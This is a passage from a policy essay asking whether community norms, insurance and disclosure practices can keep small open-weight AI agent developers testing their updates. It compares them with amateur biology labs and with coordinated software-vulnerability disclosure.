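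Agent projects may have more influence, because many developers keep the default settings. If a popular scaffold kept new adapters out of service until they passed a test, thousands of developers would have an update gate without building one. Shared test suites would save much of the 80 hours in the table. Zhang used public collections of agent tasks, and Akhtyamov has released the credit benchmark, but a small developer also needs tests for refusals and leaked data. Some test questions should stay private, because published questions may end up in the training data.

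### Amateur biology

Amateur biologists faced a similar problem when cheap equipment let them work outside universities and companies. In 2011 their network, DIYbio.org, held meetings in London and San Francisco to write a code of ethics. According to *The Promissory Visions of DIYbio* (Erikainen, 2022), the members wanted a single global code but ended up with two. Both codes cover transparency, safety and peaceful purposes. The entire safety directive in each is "Adopt safe practices" (Mehlman, Conlon and Pearlman, 2023, *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation*).

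Shared laboratories probably influenced amateur biologists more than the codes did, because amateurs needed the equipment and the laboratories could attach conditions to its use. At BioCurious, in California, everyone who uses the wet lab must take a safety orientation, whatever their training, and a committee reviews work with organisms that are not on an approved list (*Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*). In *Make your own laboratory*, some Canadian amateurs say it is hardly possible to work without the community's guidance. The authorities also gave amateurs a reason to cooperate. The FBI raided basement laboratories in 2004 and 2008, but later began attending meetings and supporting safety training.

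Norms had less influence on people who worked alone. Suppliers agreed to ship genetic material only to businesses, but amateurs reported getting around this by inventing company names. In 2017 one well-known amateur livestreamed himself injecting gene-editing material. Cost was also a problem. DIYbio.org's free safety advice service closed because liability insurance was too expensive. During the pandemic, an online platform set up a safety board and published guidelines, but *Navigating biosafety concerns within COVID-19 do-it-yourself (DIY) science* traces this success to a decade of earlier work, much of it with outside funding.

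Mehlman and colleagues still consider self-governance adequate for amateur biology. They know of no dangerous lapses in community laboratories and worry that strict rules would drive experimenters underground. This record is only partly reassuring for AI, because risky biology takes practical skill that most amateurs lack. The two founders don't need years of laboratory practice. They also don't need a shared laboratory, so they could work at home, where no safety committee can turn them away.

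Insurance might transfer better to small AI developers. Amateur rocketry associations publish safety codes and offer members liability insurance. An association of small AI developers could do the same for members who use an update gate, and those members could lose their coverage if they stopped using it.

### Disclosure of software flaws

Coordinated disclosure, the practice of reporting software flaws privately before publishing them, worked because both sides gained. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) describes the exchange from experience leading the security team for the Go programming language. The researcher offers a valuable finding and keeps it confidential, and the developers respond quickly and give credit in return. A project that ignored such reports would show that it did not care about its users, which Valsorda considers rightly shameful.

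AI has weakened this exchange within about a year. Attackers and maintainers can now find the same flaws with the same models, so a report is worth less and secrecy protects less. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, reports seeing attempts to exploit a flaw minutes after opening a public request to fix it. Disclosed flaws passed 100,000 for the year on 13 November 2026, more than double the total for 2025, according to Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*

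Small projects struggle to handle large numbers of vulnerability reports. curl, a widely used data transfer tool, stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026 after a flood of invented ones. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that later reports were much better, but that each still takes hours or days to assess. Two founders who published a contact address for reporting faults in their agent could face the same problem.

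The norm of coordinated disclosure persists, but it has changed. Anthropic cut its waiting period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026) argues that disclosure still has to depend on people and trust. Even 30 days is a long time for an adapter that its developer may replace the next night.

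### Whether norms are enough below the frontier

Relying on norms is reasonable when a model is well below the frontier. Such a model gives malicious users few abilities they couldn't get elsewhere, and most of the likely harms are accidents that the developer also wants to avoid. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to models near the frontier partly to avoid burdening everyone else who works with open weights. Norms can also change quickly, as the new disclosure deadlines show, whereas the EU has yet to settle what counts as a substantial modification. A law that covered every hobbyist would also be nearly impossible to enforce.

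Competition discourages developers from using the gate. A rival that skips it saves 110 hours of preparation and can release every night. The rival's agent may also look better, since the version without the gate scored slightly higher on the final test in Zhang's experiment (35.0% against 34.2%). Customers notice a new skill immediately, but they may not notice that an agent has stopped refusing requests it used to refuse until someone exploits the change.

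Shame and reputation work on people who use their own names, but an anonymous developer who uploads a faulty adapter can open a new account the next day. Models well below the frontier also become more capable every year, so norms that are adequate for today's small developers may not remain so for long.

Norms therefore seem sufficient for most private hobbyists, who put few other people at risk, but will do little about anonymous uploaders. The paid service is the uncertain case, because its founders have a reputation to protect but its customers can't see whether they are careful. Customers could ask for the date and results of the latest tests before they sign up, and insurers could ask for the same. The answer would mean little unless someone other than the founders could run the tests.
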